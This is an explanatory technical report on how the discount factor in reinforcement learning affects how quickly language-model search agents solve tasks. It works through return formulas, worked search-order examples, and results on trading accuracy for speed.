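# The discount factor and the incentive to solve tasks quickly in reinforcement learning of language-model agents

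## How language-model agents are trained by reward, and where the discount factor comes in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior so that high rewards become more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date the first large-scale use of the method on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 on human judgments of its answers. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which are models that work on a task over several steps, often with a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

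The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. If γ is below 1, an agent rewarded only for finishing a task gains by finishing sooner, whereas at γ = 1 the delay makes no difference. Most training of language-model agents uses γ = 1, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

### An agent that searches for answers

The main example will be the kind of agent trained in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The agent receives a factual question and may query a search engine, which returns three passages from a copy of Wikipedia. After reading them, the agent either searches again or gives its final answer. The reward is 1 if that answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The wording of the queries and the number of searches do not affect the reward.

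In one example from Jin and colleagues, an agent was asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. It searched for the perfume and found that it was Britney Spears's, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It already had the answer, but it ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before giving it. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification. The agent received a reward of 1, the same as if it had answered after the second search.

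A few terms are necessary to discuss such cases. A *turn* is one response by the agent together with the reply of the environment, which here is the search engine. The perfume question took four turns, three for searches and one for the answer. Four was also the *turn limit*, the maximum number of turns allowed, after which an unfinished attempt counts as failed. The *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from the question to the final answer or the cutoff. In symbols, close to those of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a trajectory of T turns is

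τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T),

where o₁ is the question, each aₜ is a response by the agent, and each later oₜ is what the environment returned after the response before it.

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next response given everything it has seen so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Because the choice is partly random, the agent can answer a question in three turns on one attempt and fail on the next. Its *success probability* is the chance that it reaches a correct result before the cutoff.

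### The return, with and without a discount

Reinforcement learning does not in general maximize the next reward but the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given turn onward, each discounted by its delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last turn).

For the search agent, every reward before the last turn is zero, so the sum has a single term. If R is the final reward, the return from turn t is γ^(T−t)·R, and the return of the whole attempt is γ^(T−1)·R. Some papers number the first step 0 and others 1. This report numbers it 1, so a success at turn T is worth γ^(T−1), and a correct answer on the first turn keeps its full value of 1.

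Suppose that two attempts at the same question both end in the correct answer, one after 5 turns and the other after 20.

| Discount factor γ | Value of success at turn 5 | Value of success at turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

Without a discount, the two attempts are worth the same. At γ = 0.9, the slower one is worth about a fifth as much as the faster one. Discounting lowers the value of slow successes, but it doesn't distinguish slow failures from quick ones, because a failed attempt is worth 0 at any γ.

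Averaging over all the attempts that a policy might make gives the quantity that training tries to increase, usually written J:

J = Σ over T of (probability of succeeding at turn T) × γ^(T−1).

When γ = 1, the second factor equals 1 and J is the success probability. Undiscounted training therefore ranks policies by accuracy alone, while a discount also favors the faster of two equally accurate policies.

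The return can also differ between turns of the same trajectory. In the 20-turn success with γ = 0.9, the return is 1 at the last turn, 0.35 at the tenth and 0.14 at the first. These *turn-level returns* let training give different credit to different turns. The alternative is a *trajectory-level reward*, a single score shared by all turns in the attempt.

### How a reward changes the model

A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, written together as θ, and training needs to know in which direction to move them. The standard tool is the policy gradient. In the form that Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive, it is

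∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model gives to its response aₜ after the history hₜ, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make this response more likely. The formula multiplies that change by the return Gₜ, and the expected value E averages the result over many attempts. In practice, the training program runs the agent on a batch of tasks, then raises the probability of each response by an amount proportional to the return that followed it. This is essentially the REINFORCE algorithm from 1992. Training requires no model of the search engine, because the engine's behavior does not depend on θ and its terms therefore drop out of the derivation.

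Raw returns are a poor training signal, however. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula makes every response in a successful attempt more likely and makes no update for failed ones. An agent that already answers nine questions in ten correctly would have nearly everything it does reinforced. Training programs therefore subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the return to get the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size determines how strong the update is. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline independent of the chosen response makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

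Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point in the text, and uses that prediction as the baseline. The critic is typically about as large as the language model. Shen and colleagues describe it as unstable when rewards are infrequent and either 0 or 1.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. For each question it samples a group of attempts, scores each of them, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

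Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The program then applies the single number Âᵢ to every piece of text that the model wrote in attempt i. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Jin and colleagues trained their agent with GRPO, sampling five attempts per question. Suppose two of the five are correct. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failed one about −0.82. If one correct attempt took two turns and the other took four, both still get +1.22. If all five are correct, every Rᵢ equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if some attempts included many needless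 searches.

### What counts as one action

The formulas above count time in steps of one action each, but a language-model agent has no single natural unit of action. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of practice environments for such agents, distinguishes three possible units. The choice matters because γ applies once per step of delay.

The first option treats each **token**, the unit in which a language model writes text, as an action. A token is typically a word or part of a word. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes this as the widely used formulation, and it is simple to extend to several turns. The search results stay in the trajectory, but the program excludes them from the update because the model did not write them. With this exclusion, the 7-billion-parameter agent of Jin and colleagues averaged 43.1% correct over seven question-answering datasets, compared with 34.3%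 without it.

A per-token discount reduces the reward according to the amount of text rather than the number of searches, and the reduction is very large. A factor of 0.95 per turn leaves a five-turn success with 81% of its value, but the same factor per token would leave the first token of a 500-token answer with less than a billionth of the final reward. Liu and colleagues observe that successful applications of the token view tend to use a single final reward and γ = 1.

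The second option treats the model's whole response in a turn as a single action. Each turn is then one time step, so discounting penalizes extra searches but not long reasoning within a response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods distribute credit, uses this formulation for agents, whose trajectories run from 10 to over 100 turns. This formulation is hard to combine with group comparison. To compare a response at turn 7 with alternatives from the same situation, the program would have to sample several continuations from turn 7. It would have to do the same at every other turn, and Liu and colleagues point out that the number of continuations grows exponentially.

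The third option avoids the problem by treating the whole interaction, or trajectory, as one action. GRPO then applies without modification, and many projects use it this way. Liu and colleagues identify two drawbacks. First, a one-step problem has no delay to discount, so this approach effectively fixes γ at 1, "removing the incentive to solve problems quickly". Second, every turn in a trajectory gets the same score. In the perfume example, the search that found the birthplace and the redundant search after it receive equal credit. Zhang gives the opposite case, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 leads to the same penalty for that call and for the dozens of correct actions that follow.

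A designer can still lower the score of a long attempt, but that changes the reward rather than the discount factor, and every turn in the attempt shares the lowered score.

### Why γ = 1 is the usual setting

Yang and colleagues surveyed current practice in 2026 and found that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1 and that other values were rarely explored. Lambert reports the same practice in training from human feedback, where it is used because the reward is given for the response as a whole, and γ = 1 helps the algorithm treat all the response's tokens as parts of one action. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a typical recent paper, defines its problem with γ = 1 and a reward that arrives only at the end. Jin and colleagues also used γ = 1 for the PPO version of their search agent.

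One exception is *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which used γ = 0.95 per token as its standard setting. On a task of continuing film reviews with a positive tone, γ = 1 reached about the same sentiment score but produced noticeably less natural text. That experiment concerned the quality of short passages, not speed, and it predates current agents. GiGPO, an agent method that assigns credit turn by turn, also uses γ = 0.95, though according to *ProCredit* (2026) its developers adopted the value without testing alternatives. Shen and colleagues note that several programs keep a γ slightly below 1 in the formula that turns the critic's predictions into advantages. This γ is meant to reduce noise over long texts and does not discount the final reward.

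A language model's return is finite even without a discount (γ = 1), because each attempt ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on length or turns, so the return is a sum of finitely many rewards. In a task that never ends, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step would have an infinite undiscounted return, and so would many worse agents, making it impossible to compare them by return. At γ = 0.9, the same rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this finiteness among the mathematical advantages of discounting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds a reason to omit the discount, which is that discounting biases an agent toward short-term rewards at the expense of later ones.

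Finiteness makes the return well defined but does not determine which behavior the return should favor. When each search takes time and money, developers may want discounting's bias toward early rewards. But extra turns are not always wasteful. The agent of Jin and colleagues searched more often as training went on, and its rewards rose over the same period. Yang and colleagues describe setting γ below 1 as a lightweight way to control length that remains largely unexplored for language models, although Liu and colleagues had already tried it on a small multi-turn game in 2025.

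## Which search strategies are best with and without discounting

A discount can lead an agent to search faster only if it changes which policy has the highest expected return. For small search problems, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate these returns exactly, without running or training a model. In some of these problems, the same strategy is best at every γ below 1, while in others the best strategy depends on how far γ is below 1.

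### Ties at γ = 1

At γ = 1, J equals the success probability, so every policy that always succeeds before the turn limit is optimal, whether it takes 3 turns or 40. Training may still produce a fast policy, but the cause would be the learning process rather than the objective.

The tie breaks as soon as γ drops below 1. If such a policy succeeds at turn T, which may vary from one attempt to the next, its expected return is E[γ^(T−1)]. For γ very close to 1, this gives

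J ≈ 1 − (1−γ)(E[T] − 1).

With a slight discount, the always-successful policies thus rank by their average number of turns. With a stronger discount, the ranking also depends on how the number of turns varies. For example, a policy that always needs 3 turns and one that needs 1 turn half the time and 5 turns the other half both average 3 turns, but at γ = 0.9 the first is worth 0.81 and the second 0.83. Delaying a success from turn 1 to turn 3 lowers its discounted value more than delaying it from turn 3 to turn 5, so the gain from finishing two turns early exceeds the loss from finishing two turns late.

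### Guessing a number between 1 and 50

Liu and colleagues use a guessing game to study the effect of γ. The environment picks a number from 1 to 50 at random, and the agent has up to 50 turns to find it. After each guess it learns whether the hidden number is higher, lower or equal. The turn limit doesn't affect strategies that never repeat a guess, because they need at most 50 turns.

Any strategy for this game corresponds to a binary search tree, as *Bounds and Algorithms for Alphabetic Codes and Binary Search Trees* (2024) explains for comparison searches in general. The first guess is at the top of the tree. It branches to two further guesses, one for the reply "lower" and one for the reply "higher", and each of those branches in the same way. A number's level in the tree is the turn at which the agent finds it. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ such trees for 50 numbers, even without counting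 strategies that waste guesses on numbers already ruled out, and all of these trees are equally good when γ = 1.

The best-known strategy is binary search, which guesses the middle of the remaining range and so halves it each time. It fills the tree level by level:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers found at this turn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Numbers found so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 50 |

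The average is (1·1 + 2·2 + 4·3 + 8·4 + 16·5 + 19·6)/50 = 4.86 guesses, and the worst case is 6. Liu and colleagues give the optimal turn count as log₂(50), or about 5.6, which is only an approximation. It is a lower limit on the average number of yes/no questions needed to tell 50 equally likely numbers apart. A guess does better than a yes/no question because it can also be correct and end the game. An agent that averages 5.6 turns is therefore close to the optimum, but about three quarters of a turn slower.

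At the other extreme, an agent could count upward from 1 and ignore the replies, which would take 25.5 guesses on average. An agent that picks at random among the numbers still possible falls between the two, with an average of 6.18 guesses. It uses every reply but does not try to split the range evenly. The expected returns are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Halving | Random possible number | Counting upward |
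|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.950 | 0.790 |
| 0.9 | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.199 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.040 |

Halving ranks first in every row with γ below 1, and a counting argument shows that no strategy can beat it. Before turn t the agent has received t − 1 replies, each "higher" or "lower", so there are at most 2^(t−1) different histories, and each leads to one guess. A strategy can therefore find at most 2^(t−1) numbers at exactly turn t, and at most 2^t − 1 by turn t. Halving reaches this maximum at every turn until the numbers run out.

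This settles the matter for all discount factors at once. If F(t) is the probability that a policy has succeeded by turn t, its expected return can also be written, for any γ below 1, as

J = (1−γ) · [F(1) + γ·F(2) + γ²·F(3) + …].

J is a weighted sum of the probabilities F(t) of having finished by turn t, and every weight is positive. A policy that is at least as likely as any other to have finished by every turn therefore has the highest J, whatever the weights are. Changing γ between 0 and 1 only shifts weight between early and late turns, so the same policy remains optimal.

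A trained agent can reach the maximum without halving the range exactly, so it doesn't have to guess 25 first. Its first guess can be any number from 19 to 32, because each side then holds at most 31 numbers, which fit into the five remaining levels.

The ranking stays the same, but the size of halving's advantage depends heavily on γ. Its lead over counting upward is 0.02 at γ = 0.999, peaks at about 0.48 near γ = 0.92 and shrinks again below that. As γ approaches 0, only a correct first guess has any value, and every strategy has the same 1-in-50 chance of making one. Halving's lead over guessing random possible numbers is more informative for training. At γ = 0.999 it is about 0.001, which would be hard to detect in a batch of sampled games. Most of the benefit comes from using the replies at all, and the rest from splitting the range well. The size of these gaps mattered as well as their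 sign when Liu and colleagues trained a model on this game at several values of γ.

The guarantee for halving also depends on all the numbers being equally likely. Baer, in *Alphabetic Coding with Exponential Costs*, treats ordered search with unequal probabilities. In his version the searcher asks yes/no questions of the form "is it at least s?" and tries to maximize

Σ w(i) · a^l(i),

where w(i) is the probability of item i, l(i) is the number of questions needed to identify it, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Apart from one factor of a, this is the discounted return with a in place of γ. Baer derives it from a deadline. The searcher has a window of opportunity that may close at any moment, and a is the chance that it stays open through one more question. The sum is then the probability of finding the item in time. A discount factor has the same reading: γ = 0.9 suits an agent whose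 user has a 10% chance of giving up after each turn.

One of Baer's examples has five items with weights 8, 1, 9, 6 and 2, totaling 26. The tree with the fewest questions on average needs 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 questions respectively, averaging 2.31. Another tree tests for the first item immediately and needs 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3 questions, averaging 2.38. At a = 0.6 this slower tree is better, with a success probability of 0.334 against 0.316. The trees are equally good at a = 0.8, and above that the one with the lower average is better. After one question, the slower tree has identified the item with probability 8/26 and the faster tree has identified nothing. After two questions, the probability is still 8/26 for the slower tree but 18/26 for the faster one. When the lead changes between two strategies like this, which one is better depends on γ.

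### Choosing which source to search first

A search agent faces the same issue when it decides where to look. Suppose that exactly one of two sources holds the answer, the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Checking either takes one turn, and the agent checks the other if the first check fails. (A further turn for stating the answer would multiply every value below by γ and leave the ranking unchanged.) The two possible orders are worth

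likelier source first: 0.7 + 0.3γ
less likely source first: 0.3 + 0.7γ.

The difference is 0.4(1−γ). It is positive for every γ below 1 and zero at γ = 1, because both orders always find the answer. At γ = 0.9, the better order is worth 0.97 and the worse one 0.93. At γ = 0.99, the difference is 0.004.

The choice becomes less obvious when the sources differ in cost. Let source A hold the answer with probability 0.2 and take one turn to check, and let source B hold it with probability 0.8 and take three. Source A might be a short summary and source B a long document that the agent has to open and page through. Starting with A brings success at turn 1 or turn 4, and starting with B brings it at turn 3 or turn 4:

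A first: 0.2 + 0.8γ³
B first: 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³.

Starting with B is better when 3γ² − γ − 1 > 0, that is, when γ is above (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77. Below that threshold, starting with A is better.

| Discount factor γ | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| 0.77 | 0.565 | 0.566 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.225 |

Trying B first takes 3.2 turns on average and trying A first takes 3.4, so a mild discount favors B first. A strong discount favors A first because A can succeed at turn 1, when the reward still has its full value. A developer who wants the lowest average number of turns would therefore get the wrong order with γ = 0.5.

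Comparing two neighboring sources in a longer list gives a general rule. If source i holds the answer with probability pᵢ and takes tᵢ turns, the agent should search the sources in decreasing order of

pᵢ · γ^(tᵢ) / (1 − γ^(tᵢ)).

When all the sources take equally long, this is decreasing order of probability, whatever γ is. As γ approaches 1, the rule becomes decreasing order of pᵢ/tᵢ, the chance of success per turn. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) traces this undiscounted rule to a 1957 exercise by Richard Bellman and notes that it is equivalent to Smith's 1956 rule for scheduling jobs. The undiscounted rule minimizes the expected search time when looking in the right place always reveals the target. In the example, pᵢ/tᵢ is 0.2 for A and about 0.27 for B, so B comes first.

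The rule for minimizing search time applies without discounting, but only if the objective depends on time. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and γ = 1, the return does not depend on time, so the ratio pᵢ/tᵢ has no effect on it.

These calculations assume that the agent keeps searching until it finds the answer. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, study a variant in which it may also stop and guess. One of K boxes contains a prize, and the agent knows the probability for each box. Every check multiplies the eventual reward by γ, while a guess ends the game at once. They prove that the agent never gains by checking any box before the likeliest one. If q is that box's probability and V(rest) is the value of continuing without it, then the best achievable value is

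V = max{ q, γ·(q + (1−q)·V(rest)) }.

The first term is the value of guessing now and the second is the value of checking first. Ding and colleagues summarize the result as a threshold rule, in which the agent guesses if q is greater than γ and otherwise checks. This rule is exact for two boxes, because one failed check reveals where the prize is. With more boxes, guessing is sometimes better under their formula even when q is below γ. For three equally likely boxes at γ = 0.4, q is only 0.33, but an immediate guess is worth 0.33 and a check is worth 0.27. In such cases the discount leads the agent to answer sooner but be wrong more often. At γ = 1 the agent should check until it is certain, and the order of the checks again makes no difference.

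An incentive for speed is not enough to solve the puzzle well, because the best order depends on probabilities that the agent may not know. Ding and colleagues gave 100 three-box puzzles to Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, without training it on the task. The prompt always included the discount factor. When it also included the probabilities, the model followed the optimal strategy in 94% of the puzzles and earned an average reward of 0.625, close to the best possible 0.649. Without the probabilities, it matched that strategy in 23% and earned 0.476. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because no agent can reliably pick the most likely box without knowing the probabilities. The model matched the optimal strategy in only 20% of the puzzles when it had the probabilities but its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

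A search agent's prompt rarely includes such probabilities, so the agent has to learn from experience which sources tend to hold which answers. Discounting during training can reward it for using that knowledge.

### Searching a hidden tree

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the question of search order to a task with many levels. The researchers had in mind tasks such as web search, where the top-ranked results are more likely to contain the desired information. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who surveyed training frameworks.)

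The agent starts at the root of a tree that it cannot see. Each node has either k children or none. Nodes without children are called leaves, and one leaf is the goal. At every step the agent moves down to a child or up to the parent. It then learns which node it has reached and whether that node is the goal, another leaf or an inner node. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Moving up from the root, moving down from a leaf or repeating an earlier move from the same node is illegal and ends the attempt.

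To succeed every time under these rules, an agent must use depth-first search, which means following a branch to its end, backing up to the nearest node with untried children, and continuing from there. If it backs up from a node before trying all its children, it can never return, because that would mean repeating a move. It can choose only the order in which it tries the children. As in the guessing game, all these policies tie at γ = 1.

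Yang, Huang and colleagues first consider balanced goals, where each child of a node is equally likely to lead to the goal. They prove that every policy that always succeeds then has the same expected path length. In the simplest case, a node with three leaves, the agent reaches the goal after 1, 3 or 5 steps, because each wrong leaf adds a step down and a step back up. The average is 3, whatever order the agent tries the leaves in. For deeper trees they repeat the argument level by level, because the untried branches are statistically interchangeable. By the same symmetry, the successful policies all have the same expected discounted return for any value of γ.

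In the guessing game, the strategies differed enormously even though all the numbers were equally likely, because a good guess speeds up the rest of the search. A wrong guess of 25, for example, eliminates about half of the remaining numbers. A wrong leaf in the hidden tree eliminates only itself, and when feedback carries so little information, search order matters only if some branches are more promising than others.

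That is the case of imbalanced goals. At each node, child 1 leads to the goal with probability p₁, child 2 with a lower probability p₂, and so on down to pₖ. The natural policy is *ranked depth-first search*, which tries the children in decreasing order of probability. Yang, Huang and colleagues prove that it has a shorter expected path than any other policy that always succeeds. They also prove that it maximizes the discounted return among all policies, including those that sometimes fail, provided that

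1 − C·(pₖ)^L < γ < 1,

where L is the maximum depth of the tree and C is a constant. A policy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*, and ranked depth-first search has this property here.

The proof shows that ranked search beats every other policy that always succeeds, at any γ between 0 and 1. As with two sources that take equally long to check, each wrong branch tried first lowers the return, so the likeliest branch should come first. The condition on γ is needed only to rule out policies that skip unlikely branches. An agent that skips a poor branch reaches the better ones sooner, and under a strong discount the time saved may outweigh the occasional failure.

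The range of γ in which ranked search is guaranteed to be best narrows quickly as trees get deeper, because (pₖ)^L shrinks exponentially. The simulations described below use three branches, the least likely with probability 0.30, and a maximum depth of 3. For these values, the explicit bound in the proof requires γ to be above about 0.985. With the same branches and a depth of 10, it would require γ to be above about 0.999998. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so ranked search may remain the best policy well below it.

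Yang, Huang and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on trees with three branches per node. The training moved from trees of depth 1 to trees of depth 2, and the tests included deeper ones. They ran two main settings:

| | Balanced goals | Imbalanced goals |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 1 | 0.9 |
| Branch probabilities | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |
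| Maximum depth in tests | 4 | 3 |
| Training iterations at depth 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Training iterations at depth 2 | 49,600 | 50,000 |
| Weight matrices trained at depth 2 | two of four | all four |

In both settings the network learned to search successfully, and its weights came to resemble the ones Yang, Huang and colleagues had built by hand. In the imbalanced setting, the hand-built weights implement ranked search. The researchers conclude that training on discounted returns recovers the ranked policy.

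Ranked search is still the best policy at γ = 0.9 on the depth-2 trees used for training in the simulation. The proof does not cover this value, but a direct calculation confirms the result. Consider an agent that has tried two of the three leaves in the most likely branch. If it skipped the third, it would reach the other branches two steps sooner, but it would lose nearly twice as much return as it gained.

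More seriously, the simulations never vary γ alone. The two settings differ in the discount, the branch probabilities, the test depth and the weights trained, and no run uses imbalanced goals at γ = 1. The comparison therefore cannot show that the discount caused the ranking. The theory does not show this either. The theorems about what training learns cover balanced goals without a discount, while the result for imbalanced goals identifies the best policy without proving that training finds it.

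An undiscounted run might well have learned some ranking of the branches too. Early in training, the network often makes illegal moves, each of which ends the attempt with no reward. A longer search gives it more chances to make one, so trying the likelier branches first would raise its success probability even at γ = 1. This incentive would weaken as illegal moves became rare. Ranking also saves few steps in this setting. On a complete tree of depth 3 with these probabilities, ranked search takes 36.5 steps on average, compared with 39 for a random order.

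## How much accuracy a discount gives up for speed

Most of the policies compared so far always succeed, so a discount could only change how quickly they succeed. A language-model agent usually fails on some questions, and it can often answer more of them correctly by taking more turns. The discount factor then also determines how much accuracy the agent should give up to save a turn.

### The exchange rate

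Suppose one policy succeeds with probability p₁ and its successes take L₁ turns, while another succeeds with probability p₂ in L₂ turns. Failed attempts are worth 0, so the expected returns are p₁·γ^(L₁−1) and p₂·γ^(L₂−1). Multiplying both by γ does not change their order, so the first policy is better when

p₁·γ^L₁ > p₂·γ^L₂.

Take a policy that succeeds 60% of the time in 10 turns and another that succeeds 80% of the time in 20.

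| Discount factor γ | 60% in 10 turns | 80% in 20 turns | Accuracy the 20-turn policy needs for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 60% |
| 0.995 | 0.574 | 0.727 | 63% |
| 0.972 | 0.465 | 0.466 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.378 | 0.302 | over 100% |

The preference switches at γ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/(L₂−L₁)), which is 0.75^(1/10), or about 0.972. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies and the difference between the two lengths. For the longer policy to be worth choosing, each extra turn has to multiply the success probability by at least 1/γ. At γ = 0.95 that is a relative gain of 5.3% per turn, or 67% over ten turns. Starting from 60%, the longer policy would need a success rate just over 100%, so even a 20-turn policy that never failed would lose to the faster one.

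The formula assumes that all of a policy's successes take equally long. If the lengths vary, the formula should use the average of γ^L over the successes, which is higher than γ^L at the average length. For example, an 80% policy that takes 2 turns in half of its successes and 38 in the other half also averages 20 turns, but at γ = 0.95 it is worth 0.44, more than the 60% policy.

### Answering from memory or searching first

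The same comparison applies to a question-answering agent that can either answer from memory or search first. Let m be its chance of being right from memory and s its chance after one search. An immediate answer is worth m and an answer after a search is worth γ·s, so the agent should search when

γ·s > m.

At γ = 1, an agent that can either answer at once or spend a turn searching first should search whenever that raises its chance of success. Suppose a search raises that chance from 85% to 93% on familiar questions and from 20% to 70% on obscure ones. With γ = 0.9, searching is worth 0.84 on a familiar question, slightly less than the 0.85 for answering at once, and 0.63 on an obscure one, compared with 0.20. The best policy therefore searches only on obscure questions. If both kinds are equally common, it is right 77.5% of the time and averages 1.5 turns, while an agent that always searches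 is right 81.5% of the time and takes 2 turns. At γ = 0.95, the best policy searches on both kinds.

The agent faces this choice again after each search. As in the box puzzles of Ding and colleagues, it gains nothing by searching further once its current answer has more than a γ probability of being right. In the perfume example with γ = 0.95, the third search could have been worthwhile only if the birthplace already found was less than 95% likely to be correct.

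Earlier searches have to be judged as part of a plan. Learning that the perfume was Britney Spears's did not answer the question, but it made the next search possible. If two searches together raise the success probability from 30% to 90%, they are worth doing whenever 0.9·γ² > 0.3, even if the first one adds nothing by itself.

### Accuracy first, then speed

A mild enough discount can favor speed without giving up any accuracy. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is so. They study models that reason at length before answering, and they count tokens as steps, but the mathematics is the same for turns. Write ε for 1 − γ, p for the success probability, L for the average length of the successful attempts and H for the maximum length. The earlier approximation for policies that always succeed then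 becomes

J = p·[1 − ε·(L − 1)] + remainder, where |remainder| ≤ ½·(H−1)(H−2)·ε².

The formula comes from replacing (1−ε)^(T−1), the value of a success at step T, with 1 − (T−1)·ε. When ε is tiny, J is almost equal to p, and length changes it only slightly. For the 80% policy at γ = 0.995, the formula without the remainder gives 0.724, close to the exact 0.727. At γ = 0.95 it is useless, giving 0.04 instead of 0.302. The approximation also gets worse as attempts get longer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the bound on the remainder falls below 0.01 only when γ is above about 0.99993.

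Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the two effects of a discount with three policies. Two always succeed, taking 4 steps with probability q and 3 steps otherwise, and one has a lower q than the other. The third takes only 2 steps but succeeds with probability p. The returns below use q = 0.2 and q = 0.6 for the first two policies and p = 0.9 for the third.

| Discount factor γ | Always succeeds, 3.2 steps | Always succeeds, 3.6 steps | Succeeds 90%, 2 steps |
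|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 0.810 |

At γ = 0.95, the discount breaks the tie between the two reliable policies in favor of the faster one, which takes 3.2 steps. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is the one that fails a tenth of the time. The change happens at about γ = 0.915. The 3.2-step policy is best for every γ between that value and 1, so it is the Blackwell optimal policy among the three.

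The main theorem of Ayoub and colleagues generalizes this. Every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest achievable success probability and, among policies with that probability, the shortest average length of successful attempts. The proof uses the expansion. If another policy had a higher success probability, its lead in the first term would outweigh any difference in length once ε was small enough, so the Blackwell optimal policy could not be best for all γ near 1. If another policy had the same success probability but shorter successful attempts on average, the first terms would cancel and the length terms would give it a higher value.

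Planning researchers had already proposed this ordering as an objective in its own right. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, considered the policies most likely to reach the goal and defined the best as the one whose successful paths have the lowest cost. He also warned that discounting may not produce this policy. His warning is compatible with the result of Ayoub and colleagues because his tasks attach different costs to different actions, and an ordinary discounted sum includes the costs of failed attempts. In their setting, a failed attempt contributes nothing to the sum.

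Whether accuracy should always come first is also debatable. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, describe a person who wants to cross a river that flows toward a waterfall. Swimming gets safer the farther upstream the person starts, and a bridge 10,000 meters upstream is perfectly safe. Under a rule that puts success first, the person always walks to the bridge, even if swimming from a much closer point is almost as safe. They prove that following such a rule can mean accepting an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in success probability. A search agent that followed it would run a hundred more searches to raise accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. A developer who would refuse that trade wants a discount that gives up some accuracy, and has to decide how much.

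### What the theorem assumes

One of the three assumptions Ayoub and colleagues make is a finite horizon, where every attempt ends after at most H steps. This limits the remainder in the expansion and makes the difference between two policies' returns a polynomial in γ, so two policies either tie at every γ or change places only a limited number of times. The assumption is convenient but not essential. A Blackwell optimal policy also exists in endless tasks, as long as the numbers of situations and actions are finite. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, trace this theorem to David Blackwell's 1962 work.

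The reward has to be binary and arrive at the end, 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, so that the expected undiscounted return equals the success probability. If a half-right answer earned 0.5, a discount factor near 1 would mainly favor a higher average score, and a policy with many half-right answers could beat one with more correct answers.

The third assumption is a finite number of policies, which guarantees that a Blackwell optimal policy exists. With finitely many policies, the ranking changes only finitely many times as γ rises toward 1, so it stays fixed after some last change below γ = 1. With infinitely many policies, the changes can continue all the way up to 1. For example, suppose a family of policies has a setting δ between 0 and 1, where each policy succeeds with probability 1 − δ², and its successes take 2 turns with probability δ and 3 turns otherwise. For every γ below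 1, some small positive δ has a higher discounted return than δ = 0, but each positive δ has a lower one once γ is close enough to 1, so no member of the family is Blackwell optimal. The loss in accuracy is small in this case, about 0.003 percentage points for the best δ at γ = 0.99.

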